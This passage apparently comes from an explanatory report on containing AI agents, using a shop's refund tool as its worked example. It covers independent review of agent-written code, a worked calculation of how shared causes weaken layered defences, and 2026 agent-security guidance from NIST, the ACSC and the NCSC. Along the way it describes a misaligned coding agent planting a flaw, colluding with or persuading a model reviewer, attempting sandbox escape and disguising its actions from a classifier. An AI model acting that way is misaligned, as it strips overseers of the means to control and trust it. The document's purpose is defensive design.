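The hardest objection to answer is that agents increasingly write the infrastructure that contains them. A misaligned coding agent that updates the refund tool could add a flaw for the support agent to use later. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before accepting them. But if the reviewer is a model, a misaligned agent may be able to persuade it or cooperate with it.

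The shop can avoid most of this problem by treating the new version of the tool as if a stranger had written it. The coding agent can't install it. The administrator replaces the old version only after a person has read the changes and the tests from the safety case have run on a machine that the agent can't reach. For the most important rules, the shop could require a formal proof and check it with a program that the agent didn't write.

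This doesn't scale well, because a company that makes thousands of changes a week can't have people read all of them carefully. It can reserve human review for the code that enforces the boundary, but it first has to know which code that is, and changes elsewhere may open a route around it. Architecture can support most of the shop's safety case, but an AI developer whose agents write much of its software has to rely more on the models' behaviour and the limits of their abilities, which is where METR's doubts matter most.

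### Layers that fail together

A second layer adds less protection if both layers can fail for the same reason, as the example of OpenAI's two network layers showed. A short formula gives the size of the reduction.

If *c* is the chance of an event that defeats both layers, and *r* is the chance that a layer otherwise fails for a reason of its own, then both fail with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*².

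Keeping each layer's total failure rate at 1% gives:

| Share of each layer's failures that come from a shared cause | Chance that both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.11% |
| Half | 0.50% |
| All | 1% |

If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the two layers fail together about eleven times as often as they would if the causes were unrelated. Adding a third layer with the same weakness reduces the rate of joint failure only from 0.108% to 0.100%, while removing the shared cause from the original two reduces it to 0.008%.

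The shop can't realistically measure rates this low. To show with 95% confidence that both layers fail together less than 0.01% of the time, it would need about 30,000 tests in a row without a joint failure, and the result would apply only to attacks like the ones it tried. A more practical approach is to list what the layers have in common:

- One administrator's account can change both.
- Both run the same software, so one flaw affects both.
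- Both get their information from one place. If the refund tool and a separate spending alarm use the same table of exchange rates, one wrong rate can mislead both.
- The same person or model wrote both, and misunderstood the same requirement.

Separate systems can also share a supplier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four of its incidents to environments that one partner built, so finding no problem in one of them would have been weak evidence about the others.

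Anthropic has since said that it should have had other layers besides the environment's configuration: explicit limits in the prompt, a process for verifying that the sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene immediately. Its new classifier blocks a suspected escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. These layers are fairly independent if the danger is a misconfigured network, but less so if it is a misaligned model, because a model that ignores the prompt may also disguise its actions from the classifier. The check that the sandbox is sealed doesn't depend on the model.

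Whether layers are independent therefore depends on the adversary. The shop should list the shared causes of failure separately for an outside attacker, a dishonest staff member and a misaligned model.

### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance in 2026 supports much of this approach, though some of the guidance is still provisional. In the US, NIST launched an initiative in February to develop standards for agent security, identity and interoperability, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also planned sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors to inform future standards. NIST's work on identity and access tokens, described earlier, is the most directly useful to someone building an agent now.

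In May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners advised organizations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. They also called for strict limits on privileges, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. The full guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), covers risks from privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-wrote the guidance, and adds that agents should ideally handle only non-sensitive work.

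The shop's agent reads customers' addresses and pays out money, so it doesn't fit that description easily. The shop could start with an agent that only answers questions about delivery times, add access to individual orders a month later, and add refunds once the safety case for them is ready.

The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) highlights the advice that organizations should decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing technical controls, and that they shouldn't rely on the model's built-in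 safety features.

The NCSC still sees some use for behavioural safeguards. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* lists carefully designed prompts among the NCSC's recommendations, along with identifying possible failures, keeping logs, making each action traceable to a system or user, and having an emergency shutdown. An organization with a safety case like the one for refunds would already have much of this in writing.

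The NCSC set a stricter condition in earlier guidance, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*: an organization that can't understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions isn't ready to deploy the agent. The shop can monitor and contain its agent's refunds. It may never fully understand why the model requested a particular refund, but it can know exactly which refunds the tool will pay.
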